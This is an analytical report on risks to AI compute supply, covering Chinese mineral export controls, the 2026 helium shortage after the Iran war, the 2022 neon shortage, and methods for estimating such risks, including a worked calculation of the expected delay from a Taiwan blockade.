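Analysts disagree about whether mineral controls give China lasting power over chipmakers. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* describes the first gallium controls as a warning and argues that China has since been "tightening the screws." *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar, 2026) finds instead that the United States showed "remarkable resilience." The country replaced Chinese gallium with supplies from Japan, Germany and Canada, and coped with the germanium controls through varied suppliers, some domestic production and recycling.

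The gallium trade gives Kumar a strong argument. The United States went more than three years without a recorded shipment of Chinese gallium metal, and its chip industry kept working. But most recycled gallium starts as scrap from factories that use new gallium, and nearly all new gallium comes from China. If China also cut off Japan and Canada for long enough, there would be less scrap to recycle. China's four-month halt in sales to Japan was too short to test this.

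Yttrium is evidence that export restrictions can cause lasting shortages. A year and a half after China began requiring export licenses, buyers abroad still couldn't find enough. The Australian company Lynas plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia by 2028, so China could make the shortage worse for the next year or more. But the high price also encourages competitors to build refineries, which will weaken China's control of the supply. A government that wants to preserve this power would use it rarely, or remind buyers of it with short suspensions of its restrictions, like the present ones.

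China can also gain from its controls without reducing chip production. A month after China announced the October 2025 rules, Washington agreed to suspend a rule that extended American export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. That was a real concession, but disagreements over AI chips and export controls were still open after the Shenzhen meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

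China would also have to expect retaliation, and its fabs depend on foreign photoresist, machines and spare parts. A full ban on mineral exports could do China's chip industry more harm than good, although a government already cut off from the best foreign chips might take that risk.

The evidence so far favors Kumar on gallium and germanium, but it does not justify the same conclusion for every material. For AI, the main danger is a long shortage of yttrium or tungsten, or a return of the October rules, strictly enforced. Running fabs could use their stocks of coated parts for a time. Toolmakers would struggle sooner, because every new etching machine needs a full set of them. The first effect would probably be delays to new fabs.

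## What happens to chipmaking when war cuts off a material?

In March 2026 the war with Iran cut off about a third of the world's helium supply, a gas that fabs can't do without. Some analysts warned that the shortage would affect chipmakers within weeks. As of early November, no fab was publicly known to have reduced output because of it.

A war can be harder to get around than an export restriction because it can stop production of a material entirely. When a material is only restricted, traders may still find a way to resell it.

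### What fabs use helium for

Etching only works properly if the wafer stays at a constant temperature, so fabs blow helium over the back of the wafer to carry heat away evenly. A single wafer may go through hundreds of etching steps, according to Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium*. Fabs also use helium to flush out toxic residue and to carry reactive chemicals into their machines. They use it to find leaks too, because its tiny atoms slip through gaps that stop other gases.

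Argon and nitrogen are cheaper than helium but remove heat less well. Mike Corbett of Linx Consulting said that fabs would already have switched if a cheaper gas worked. Even switching to a new helium supplier can take months of testing, because the gas has to be extremely pure.

### How Qatar's supply disappeared

Helium is found underground mixed with natural gas. Qatar chills its natural gas into a liquid to ship it by tanker. Helium stays a gas at that temperature and collects in what is left over. This makes helium cheap to recover, but its production stops whenever the natural gas plants do. Qatar produced about 63 million cubic meters of helium in 2025, a third of the world's output. Nearly all of Qatar's helium came from one industrial complex, Ras Laffan.

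Reports differ on when the supply stopped. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* dates the first strikes on Ras Laffan to February 28 and the declaration of force majeure (notice that events beyond a company's control prevent it from meeting its contracts) to March 2. But February 28 was the day the war began, and the official statements in S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026) put both the drone attack and the production halt on March 2.

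QatarEnergy, the state company, announced force majeure on March 4, according to MEED's *QatarEnergy issues force majeure to customers*. Argus Media's *QatarEnergy issues force majeure to some LNG buyers* (2026) reported that some buyers had notices by March 3, which may explain part of the confusion. Missiles then hit Ras Laffan on March 18 and early on March 19.

The missiles did the most lasting damage, but the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off far more helium. QatarEnergy expected repairs to its damaged gas plants to take three to five years and the damage to reduce its helium exports by about 14%, according to The Peninsula's *Missile attacks cause estimated loss of $20 billion in annual revenue* (2026). That reduction is less than 5% of world supply. The undamaged plants had to stop because tankers couldn't leave and the storage tanks would soon have been full, as an analyst explained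 in Riviera's *LNG supply set to be interrupted for weeks*.

By mid-June QatarEnergy was ready to restart its undamaged plants and could have returned them to full output within a month, according to gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026). gCaptain's *Qatar Sends First LNG Shipment Through Hormuz in Three Weeks* (2026) reported that an attack on a tanker then stopped gas shipments for more than three weeks in July. In early November, Qatar was loading gas tankers at about half the prewar rate, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026).

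Helium production may have partly recovered along with natural gas, but *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that exports were still severely curtailed in late October.

### How long can a fab hold out?

A plant's time to survive is how long it can run after losing a supply. Its time to recover is how long the supply takes to return, from the old source or a new one. If the time to recover is longer than the time to survive, the plant has to stop.

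Take a fab that has 60 days of helium in stock and loses 65% of its deliveries. That is roughly South Korea's position, since it bought 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Aris (2026), in *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*. The other 35% keeps arriving, so each day the fab takes only 0.65 of a day's supply from its stock:

60 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 92 days

If the fab also cuts its need by 20% of normal use, it lasts much longer:

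60 ÷ (0.65 − 0.20) ≈ 133 days

If helium from a new supplier took 120 days to arrive, the savings would prevent a four-week shutdown of the fab. Cutting use by 40% would make the stock last 240 days, and the fab could run indefinitely if savings and new deliveries together covered the missing 65%.

June 2 is 92 days after the March 2 halt. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly began 2026 with enough helium to last through at least June (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI economy runs on helium*). That gave them time to find other suppliers, but not enough to wait for Qatari supply to resume.

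Fabs can't easily extend that time by filling more containers with liquid helium. The containers keep it cold for only 35 to 48 days before it warms up and escapes through safety valves, according to *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026). Larger reserves have to be kept as gas, mostly in suppliers' underground caverns.

### How the fabs kept running

Helium was available from other suppliers, especially in the United States, but moving it took time. It is shipped in special containers that cost about $1 million each, and about 200 of the industry's roughly 2,000 were stuck in the Middle East. Helium consultant Phil Kornbluth expected the shortage to be worst while suppliers moved containers to other producers. He thought this shift could eventually make up for more than half of the loss, according to Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026).

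By mid-July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were buying more of their helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). The change was large for Taiwan, which had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

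Existing caverns hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year, Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of the ratings agency Moody's told Petroni and Orru in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. The gas supplier Linde opened a helium cavern in Beaumont, Texas, in July 2025 that can hold 85 million cubic meters, about half of the world's yearly demand. Its competitor Air Products drew on its own cavern in Beaumont to keep customers supplied.

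TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses, according to Hutcheson (2026) in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, a note for the research firm TechInsights. Corbett told Scientific American that chip plants don't recycle helium, but he was probably describing ordinary fabs, since the ratings agency Fitch attributes recovery rates this high only to leading ones. A fab that recovers 80% of its helium can run for 300 days on a stock that would last 60 days without recycling.

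**Rationing.** Moody's puts world helium supply in 2025 at about 184 million cubic meters and demand at 170 million. Without Qatar's 63 million, supply would have been 121 million, 29% less than demand. Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium, or about 43 million cubic meters, so the remaining supply could have met their needs nearly three times over.

Some buyers had to go without helium. Kornbluth expected hospitals and chipmakers to get most of what they needed, while sellers of party balloons might get nothing. But chipmakers weren't completely protected: Polar Semiconductor, which has a fab in Minnesota, said one of its three suppliers had restricted its allocation, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

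The spot price of helium, paid for immediate delivery, doubled within three weeks of the halt, but spot sales normally make up only about 2% of the market. Prices under longer contracts rose less. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% starting in July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

Helium accounts for about 0.5% to 1% of a chip's production cost, so a 30% increase in its price adds at most 0.3% to that cost. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected to lose somewhat more, about half a percentage point of profit margin each quarter, perhaps because it was also paying to secure extra supplies.

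### Who was right?

The warnings about helium in March were alarming. "There is a tsunami coming," Kornbluth told The New York Times, in an article that the Oman Observer reprinted as *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* (2026). Tom's Hardware wrote that fabs were weeks away from feeling the loss. QFC, Qatar's financial center, warned that chip production worldwide could face "meaningful constraints" if the disruption lasted through the summer.

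Others expected the helium shortage to have little effect. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, predicted it would most likely be a "nothing burger" for chip sales. Sales had on average been slightly above trend in the 12 months after nine earlier disasters that hit the chip industry. In April, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) forecast no severe disruption because chipmakers had reserves, recycling and other suppliers, and could outbid other industries.

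Hutcheson and Oxford Economics were right about chip production. In June, TSMC expected no significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported none. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had still avoided broad disruption at the end of July. In November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant. Some fabs may have made small cuts without announcing them, but a large loss of output at TSMC or SK Hynix would have been hard to hide from customers already waiting for chips.

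QFC's warning was wrong, because the disruption outlasted the summer and chip production wasn't constrained. Kornbluth's forecasts were better than the word "tsunami" suggests. He correctly predicted a helium shortage, but he also expected chipmakers to get a large allocation. He told Scientific American that an existing 15% surplus would offset about half of the 30% loss. Based on Moody's figures, the surplus works out to only 8%, so it probably protected fabs less than their ability to outbid other buyers did.

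Hutcheson's forecast was better than the reasoning behind it. He credited the industry's supply chain managers, whom he called the best in the world, but chipmakers don't need exceptional managers to outbid balloon sellers. Nine disasters are also a small sample, and an average can hide one very bad case. The warnings may have helped prevent what they predicted, since GlobalFoundries had begun securing extra supplies before the end of March.

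### Neon in 2022

Chipmakers had been through a similar shock four years earlier. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, and both stopped work when Russia invaded in 2022. Fabs need neon for the lasers that print most of a chip's layers. Neon prices rose severalfold, but chip production held up.

Chipmakers were partly prepared for the 2022 neon shortage because of an earlier price shock. Neon prices rose by about 600% around the time Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and the industry responded by finding more suppliers and lasers that used less gas. In 2022 fabs also had stocks to draw on, Chinese producers increased output, and SK Hynix began buying neon made in South Korea. The shock led more fabs to invest in recycling, according to Moody's. Demand for chips also weakened later that year, which made the shortage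 easier to manage.

| | Neon, 2022 | Helium, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply lost | About half of chip-grade output | About a third of all output |
| Price | Several times higher | Spot price more than doubled; contracts rose less |
| Source | Air, mostly at large steelworks | Certain natural gas fields |
| Chipmakers' share of demand | Most purified neon | About a quarter |
| Known cuts in chip output | None | None |

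Neon was harder to secure than helium in one respect. Chipmakers were its main buyers, so they couldn't get much more by outbidding other industries. They needed new producers and had to use less. But any country with suitable air-separation plants can produce neon, whereas helium comes only from gas fields that contain enough of it.

### Bromine and other products

David Pan of Moody's said that AI chips depend on Israeli bromine as well as Qatari helium. Fabs etch silicon with hydrogen bromide, a bromine compound. Israel extracts bromine from the Dead Sea and is one of the largest producers, so a missile strike on its plants could have caused a serious shortage. But Israel's exports don't pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and Jordan, China and the United States also produce bromine. No chipmaker is publicly known to have cut output in 2026 for lack of bromine.

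The strikes on Ras Laffan also cut Qatar's sulfur exports by about 6%. Fabs clean wafers with sulfuric acid, but oil refineries in many countries produce sulfur, so this was a much smaller threat. Because of the war, South Korea's government was monitoring 14 chipmaking materials, including helium.

### When would a lost material stop production?

When a material is a tiny part of a chip's cost, chipmakers can pay much more for it, but that protects their supply only if someone has some to sell. Carmakers would have paid far more for Nexperia's cheap chips in 2025, but they had small stocks and no tested replacement. When chipmakers lost Qatar's helium, they had stocks and other suppliers, and the best fabs needed little new gas because they recycled most of what they used.

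The greatest danger would come from a material that chipmakers use up quickly, can't recycle and buy from a single region. The danger would be greater still if few other industries used the material, because chipmakers could get little extra supply by outbidding other buyers.

Helium could still run short. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April to protect its domestic supply, and China temporarily banned exports on July 10 (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*). Both steps leave Asian fabs more dependent on the United States, where a hurricane could disrupt both Linde's and Air Products' helium caverns in Beaumont, near the Gulf Coast. The US government completed the sale of its own helium system in 2024, and in October 2026 it added helium to its list of critical materials.

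The world produces about 190 million cubic meters of helium a year, including 63 million from Qatar and 81 million from the United States. If American production stopped while Qatar's was still offline, about 46 million would be left, barely more than chipmakers alone use. Part of that supply would be Russian helium, which Western sanctions restrict, and hospitals would need some of the rest.

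## How can the risks be estimated?

To estimate any of these risks, we need the probability that the event happens in a given year and the amount of compute lost if it does. The loss is usually easier to estimate, because manufacturers quote delivery times for transformers, and a fab that stops for three months loses about three months of chips. The probability is harder because it depends on decisions by a few governments, and there is little precedent to estimate from. These governments have never blockaded Taiwan and have only recently begun to bomb data centers.

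Analysts use several methods to estimate these risks. Some give only a probability and others only a loss, so a full assessment usually has to combine them.

### Multiplying a chain of probabilities

One method splits an event into steps. The forecaster estimates the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened, then multiplies the results. For two steps:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

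This method needs a complete list of steps and a judgment about each, but no data. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used it in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* to forecast "transformative AGI," which they define as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. Five of their ten steps are technical, such as making the AI cheap enough to run and producing enough chips. The other five require that progress not be derailed by heavy regulation, a slowdown prompted by AI itself, a severe war, a pandemic or a depression. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%.

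For the war step, they put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would push transformative AGI past 2042 at 75%:

0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30

That leaves a 70% chance that war doesn't get in the way.

Most of the 40% comes from the risk of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. After surveying other people's forecasts, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned toward roughly 30% for such an attack and 10% for a global war. They then raised their estimate because they think a country close to AGI would give its rivals more reason to attack. They chose 75% because they think an invasion would cut TSMC's deliveries to AI companies for years, even if China won without bloodshed and other countries responded only with sanctions. The remaining 25% covers limited wars and wars that start too late to matter.

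Long chains of probabilities like this one have a poor reputation. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplied together, these gave Trump less than a 2% chance of winning the nomination, but he won it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the case to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. The first mistake he lists, in a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is to multiply absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fifth is higher than it seemed at the start.

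Multiplying the probabilities is valid, since the equation above always holds. But people find it hard to imagine a world in which all the earlier steps have happened, and they tend to overlook other routes to the same result. Both problems affect the war step. This step assumes that chip production has already expanded enormously, in which case much of it would probably be outside Taiwan. A 30% chance of derailment looks too high for that world, because it is based on how concentrated production was in 2023. The chain also has no step for events that speed AI up, although a war or an arms race could lead governments to spend heavily on it.

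Removing the war step would raise the estimated chance of transformative AGI by 2043 only from 0.4% to 0.57%. A reader can therefore reject the overall estimate and still find the war estimate useful.

Since 2023, about three and a half years have passed without a war over Taiwan. If the 40% chance of war was spread over the period to the end of 2042 at a constant yearly rate, the chance of war in the remaining years is about 34%, and the chance of derailment falls from 30% to about 26%.

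Two of the ways that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought war could hold back AI have since occurred. Armies have destroyed parts of data centers, and the war with Iran closed a shipping route that chipmakers relied on. The world's compute still grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The 75% applies only to severe wars, so this growth doesn't contradict it. But these events suggest that a war can affect data centers and the supply of chip materials without being severe as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define it.

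The expected date of AGI matters more than either of these, because war can derail AGI only if it comes first. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that readers who expect AGI within five or ten years may want to cut the derailment odds substantially. At the same constant rate, the chance of severe war is about 17% over seven years, compared with 40% over the whole period.

### Asking forecasters

A forecasting question names an event, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. People answer with a probability, or trade on a prediction market, where the price is treated as a probability. The method needs a clear question, and forecasters who have a good record or money at stake.

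Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected dozens of such forecasts. The yearly rates in the table assume a constant risk over the period of each forecast.

| Forecasters | Event | Forecast | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six superforecasters, 2021 | China–Taiwan conflict with at least 100 deaths | 14% in five years | 3% |
| Metaculus, 2023 | Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 40% by 2035 | About 4% |
| Metaculus, 2023 | Chinese blockade of Taiwan | 45% by 2035 | About 5% |

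(Superforecasters are people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from its users.)

These forecasts are old, and none of them covers how many chips would be lost. Deaths don't settle that, since a blockade could stop the fabs without killing anyone and a clash that killed 100 sailors might not delay any shipments. Anyone using such a forecast also has to estimate how often the event would lead to the loss in question.

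Small prediction markets are unreliable for unlikely events. When a contract that pays $1 sells for five cents, a trader who thinks the event is impossible has to risk 95 cents to win five. Every dollar a manipulator spends pushing the price up therefore takes $19 to offset. If banks pay 5% interest and the question runs for a year, the trader does about as well by leaving the money in the bank. A price of five cents can therefore reflect a probability anywhere from zero to somewhat above 5%.

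Skilled forecasters also disagree. In October 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. Six weeks later the forecasting company Good Judgment put the chance at 5%. Russia didn't detonate one, but a single outcome can't show which estimate was better. With hundreds of questions, researchers can check whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, but there are too few questions about major wars to do this.

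Polls of experts need particular care, because the share of experts who predict a war isn't the chance of a war. If every expert thought the chance was 20%, none would predict war, and the poll would show 0%. In three yearly polls, between 6% and 11% of international relations scholars predicted that China would use force against Taiwan in the next year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried reading those shares as rough probabilities, which gave a 71% chance of conflict over 15 years.

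### Using war games

In a war game, people play each side of a conflict under set rules, from a starting point the designers choose. The game can show how the conflict might unfold and which decisions change the result, as the CSIS blockade games did, but it can't show how likely the starting point is, because the designers assumed it.

An analyst can combine war game results with a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a blockade a 1% chance each year, and a 30% chance that the United States would then stay out. If the fabs stop in nearly every game in which Taiwan acts alone, the yearly chance of that outcome is about 0.3%. The games provide evidence only about whether the fabs would stop, not about the forecaster's two probabilities. Their rules also contain the designers' guesses, such as how many ships a submarine can sink, and replaying a game doesn't correct errors in those guesses.

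### Reading insurance prices

Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so their prices are evidence of how likely they think it is. Ordinary property policies exclude war largely because one war can destroy many insured buildings at once and bankrupt the insurer. Owners can buy separate terrorism cover, or a broader political violence policy that may also cover war, rebellion and riots.

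Before the war with Iran, $100 million of war and terrorism cover in the Gulf cost $250,000 a year, according to prices from the insurance broker Aon reported in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026). In April 2026, a month into the war, it cost $5 million.

An insurer that wants to avoid a loss has to charge at least the expected payout, which is the probability of a claim times its size. If every claim used up the full $100 million, the probability could be no higher than the premium divided by the cover:

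$5 million ÷ $100 million = 5% a year

The same calculation gives 0.25% for the price before the war. Both figures are upper bounds because the premium also covers the insurer's costs and profit. If only 60% of the premium goes to claims, the 5% estimate falls to 3%.

The bound is rough, however, and it can be wrong in either direction:

- **Partial damage.** If the average claim is only half the cover, a 5% premium is consistent with a 10% chance of a claim.
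- **Small policies on large buildings.** A fire in one hall of a multibillion-dollar site could use up $100 million of cover. The 5% is then a limit on the chance of $100 million in damage, and the chance of losing the whole site should be much lower.
- **Cancellation.** Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026) describes insurers canceling cover at short notice. An insurer that can leave when tension rises isn't really taking on a full year of risk, so it can charge less.
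- **Government support.** US law requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, and the federal government shares the largest losses. American terrorism premiums can therefore be lower than the risk would justify.
- **Scarcity.** Insurers may charge far more than the expected payout when few of them are willing to sell.

Scarcity probably inflated the Gulf prices. Before the war, a developer could buy up to $3 billion of cover for one data center, but by April Aon could arrange at most about $100 million. At Epoch AI's building cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, $3 billion would replace about 79 MW of AI computing, and $100 million less than 3 MW. *War-risk withdrawals and rate hikes pressure Gulf reinsurance market* (Bolivar, 2026) reported that insurers were also withdrawing from shipping and that a $20 billion facility backed by the US government was entering the market. Other prices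 from the same weeks are similar to Aon's. S&P Global Ratings put war cover for Gulf real estate at 6% to 8% of the property's value, up from well below 1% in peacetime (Business Insurance, *Middle East firms rush for war cover*, 2026).

The price before the war was probably too low. A war within the year doesn't prove that 0.25% was too low, but Joe Peiser of Aon told Hoffman that insurers had $50 billion of such policies active in the Middle East, and he expected their losses to exceed the $750 million that the war in Ukraine had cost insurers in four years. If insurers had charged 0.25% on all $50 billion, they would have collected $125 million a year, so a $750 million loss would equal six years of premiums. Unlike with fires and storms, insurers have no special knowledge of what Iran's government will do.

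Insurance payouts are also a poor guide to total damage. MEED's *Insurers will only cover a fraction of war damage* explains that policy limits leave owners and governments to bear most of the cost of the Gulf's wrecked oil and gas plants.

### Weighting losses by their probability

An expected-loss model multiplies the loss in each scenario by its probability and adds up the results:

expected loss = p₁ × loss₁ + p₂ × loss₂ + …

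Modelers can estimate the probabilities of natural disasters from long records. The map of US data centers by Esparza and colleagues uses a federal index that measures risk by the expected yearly loss from earthquakes, hurricanes and other hazards. Wars and export bans have no comparable record, so modelers have to estimate their probabilities another way.

Nassar, Pineault and colleagues built such a model for the US Geological Survey (USGS) in *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (2025). The model covers 84 minerals and more than 1,200 scenarios. In each scenario, one country stops supplying the United States with one mineral for a year. The model estimates the damage to American industries in much the same way as the agency's earlier study of gallium and germanium.

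The researchers' main addition is a probability for each scenario. They assigned 100% to 17 minerals that China had already restricted or banned from export to the United States. They estimated nearly all the rest with machine-learning models trained on countries' past trade barriers and their importance as exporters. The average probability across all scenarios is 4%.

| Mineral and supplier | Chance in a year | Loss of US GDP if supply stops | Expected yearly loss |
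|---|---|---|---|
| Samarium, China | 100% | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Rhodium, South Africa | 4% | $64.3 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Gallium, China | 100% | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Tungsten, China | 100% | $0.54 billion | $0.54 billion |
| Yttrium, China | 100% | $0.30 billion | $0.30 billion |
| Palladium, South Africa | 4% | $1.05 billion | $0.04 billion |

(Samarium is a rare earth used in heat-resistant magnets. Carmakers use rhodium and palladium in catalytic converters.)

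The researchers recommended listing every mineral with a total expected loss above $2 million a year. The US government used the method for its final list in November 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). Because the results are in dollars, officials can compare them with the cost of a stockpile or a new refinery.

The probabilities are the weakest part of the estimate. A value of 100% means a complete cutoff for a year, but for many of these minerals China only required export licenses and some shipments continued, so the model overstates the expected loss. It may understate the loss where a country has rarely restricted exports before, because a model trained on past restrictions is least reliable for a government's first one. For example, it gives Russia only a 4% chance of cutting off palladium, which the researchers admit might seem low given recent tensions.

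The dollar losses are uncertain too. The new estimate for gallium is less than half the earlier study's $3.1 billion, while the new estimate for germanium is $0.8 billion, twice the earlier figure. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies define a cutoff. Both the model and the earlier study leave out most of the damage that a shortage at Taiwan's fabs would cause.

### Turning lost compute into lost time

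For AI, delay is often a more useful measure of damage than dollars lost. The world's compute grows so fast that losing part of it returns the total to its level at an earlier date.

Suppose installed compute grows by a factor of g each year, so that g = 3 means it triples. If a country loses a share x of its compute, what remains is as much as it had D years earlier:

g^(−D) = 1 − x

Solving for D gives the delay in years, where ln is the natural logarithm:

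D = ln(1 ÷ (1 − x)) ÷ ln g

If capacity triples every year (g = 3), losing 11% of it causes a delay of about 1.3 months. In a country that is short of chips, where capacity might grow only 20% a year (g = 1.2), the same loss causes a delay of about 7.7 months. The sites that Ukraine hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity, but the 20% growth rate is only an illustration, so 7.7 months isn't an estimate of Russia's actual delay.

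A cut in deliveries works differently. Over T years, normal deliveries would multiply the stock by g^T. If a share y of those deliveries never arrives, the stock at the end is this fraction of what it would have been:

(1 − y) + y × g^(−T)

The delay at the end of the interruption is therefore:

D = −ln[(1 − y) + y × g^(−T)] ÷ ln g

If deliveries stop completely, y is 1 and the formula reduces to D = T. A one-year stop therefore causes a one-year delay, however fast compute was growing.

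For the world today, g is about 2.5, the yearly growth in chip sales given in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). This is growth in sales of new chips, not in the total stock, but if sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock ends up growing at the same rate.

| Yearly growth (g) | 11% of the stock destroyed | 30% fewer deliveries for a year | No deliveries for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
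| 1.2, a country short of chips | 7.7 months | 3.4 months | 12 months |
| 2.5, the world now | 1.5 months | 2.6 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 1.3 months | 2.4 months | 12 months |

Fast growth helps a country recover from the destruction of chips because new deliveries soon replace them, but it makes little difference when deliveries themselves fall. Growth rates have also changed quickly. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023. At that rate, losing 11% would have set a country back only about three weeks.

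Both formulas assume that growth is steady and that no old chips are retired. If chips wear out during a one-year stoppage, the stock shrinks, and the stoppage delays growth by more than a year.

They also assume that deliveries return to normal afterward, either on the original schedule or on a later one. If factories return to their originally planned output, the delay shrinks because later deliveries are much larger than the loss. At g = 3, the 1.3-month delay falls to 0.4 months after a year. But if the war also held up the construction of new fabs, every later delivery would be late and the delay could last for years.

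### A worked assessment of a Taiwan blockade

Take a Chinese blockade that interrupts the supply of AI chips to the rest of the world. Different readings of the word "low" gave yearly probabilities of conflict from 0.2% to 3.2%, so 1% is a reasonable middle value. If advanced packaging can't move out of Taiwan quickly, the world outside China loses about 90% of its deliveries. Assume that the interruption lasts a year, including the time needed to restart the fabs, and that g is 2.5. At the end of that year, the stock would be 46% of what it would otherwise have been:

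0.1 + 0.9 × 2.5^(−1) = 0.46

The delay is then about ten months:

−ln(0.46) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 0.85 years

Multiplying by the 1% chance gives the expected delay for each year in which the risk exists:

0.01 × 0.85 = 0.0085 years, or about 3 days

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values. The short interruption would follow a blockade of about two months that ruined the wafers in production. The long one would require serious damage to the fabs or the power grid.

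| Input | Low | Middle | High | Expected delay at the low and high values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 0.2% | 1% | 3.2% | 0.6 and 9.9 days |
| Length of interruption | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years | 1.6 and 7.4 days |
| Share of deliveries lost | 60% | 90% | 100% | 1.8 and 3.7 days |
| Yearly growth (g) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.2 and 3.0 days |

The expected delay depends most on the yearly probability. Moving from the low to the high value of that probability multiplies the expected delay by 16, compared with less than five for the length of the interruption and about two for the share lost. The growth rate hardly affects the result. Refining the count of chips made in Arizona would therefore help little while the yearly probability remains so uncertain.

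The expected delay ranges from about five hours, if the first three inputs are all at their low values, to 35 days, if all three are at their high values. Giving only a single figure of three days would create a false sense of precision.

Days of delay can also be used to compare very different threats. Destroying Colossus 2, which has about 4% of the world's compute, would set the world's compute back by about 16 days. For this risk to match the three days of expected delay from a blockade, the yearly chance of total destruction would have to be about 19%, which is implausibly high for a site in Tennessee. The blockade is clearly the larger risk to the world's compute, though the company that owns Colossus 2 could reasonably rank the two differently.

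### Common errors

**Treating linked events as independent can understate the risk.** Analysts who assume that neighboring availability zones fail independently can greatly underestimate the chance of losing several at once. The USGS model similarly considers a cutoff of palladium from South Africa and one from Russia, each with a yearly chance of about 4%, but never both together. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 0.16% of years. If a Russian cutoff made a South African one 25% likely, perhaps because both governments were responding to the same crisis, the figure would be about 1%. A double cutoff would also cause a much larger loss than the two separate losses added together, because in the model each country's exports soften the effect of losing the other's.

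The same error exaggerates the chance that *anything* will go wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include a separate 5% chance that a depression delays AGI, based on how often depressions have happened. But a war over Taiwan might well cause a depression, in which case some of that 5% is already included in their estimate of the risk from war and is counted twice.

**Estimating a rate from a few cases.** NBC News counted at least 27 attacks on data centers, all in a handful of conflicts. The number of wars is a better guide to how often such attacks begin, and it is very small. A long peace isn't very informative either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted 44 years of unofficial ceasefire between China and Taiwan up to 2023, which makes 47 by now. If the yearly chance of war had been constant, 47 years without war would be consistent with any value from almost zero to about 6%, at 95% confidence.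 Estimates of 0.2% and 3.2% a year both fit this record. The chance has surely changed, though, because China's navy is far stronger than it was in 1979.

**An average can hide a rare but severe loss.** In the USGS table, samarium has a higher expected loss than rhodium. But the model treats a samarium cutoff as certain, with a loss of $4.5 billion, while it gives rhodium a 1-in-25 chance each year of a $64 billion loss. A government could absorb the samarium loss every year and still need a plan for rhodium. The Department of the Interior, which oversees the USGS, warned that an actual disruption would cost far more than the probability-weighted figures suggest.

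The three days of expected delay from a blockade have the same problem, because the actual delay in any year is either nothing or many months. Over ten years, a 1% yearly risk adds up to almost 10%.

Even the ten-month figure leaves out the risk of much longer delays, because it assumes that every blockade interrupts deliveries for exactly a year. If the interruption instead has a 60% chance of lasting six months, a 30% chance of lasting one year and a 10% chance of lasting three years, the average delay falls to under nine months. However, there is then a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a disruption that sets the world outside China back by two years.

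## What reduces the risks, and what does it cost?

Copying data to another country is the cheapest protection against an attack on a data center, and it worked well in 2026. Keeping the computing running costs far more because it takes either a stronger building or a second set of chips. New fabs and refineries take years to build, so most announced government programs would help little in a crisis before 2028.

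### Five ways to protect a data center

| Measure | What it helps against | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building out of range | Drones and missiles | Power and network links in remote places | Little, and drones keep flying farther |
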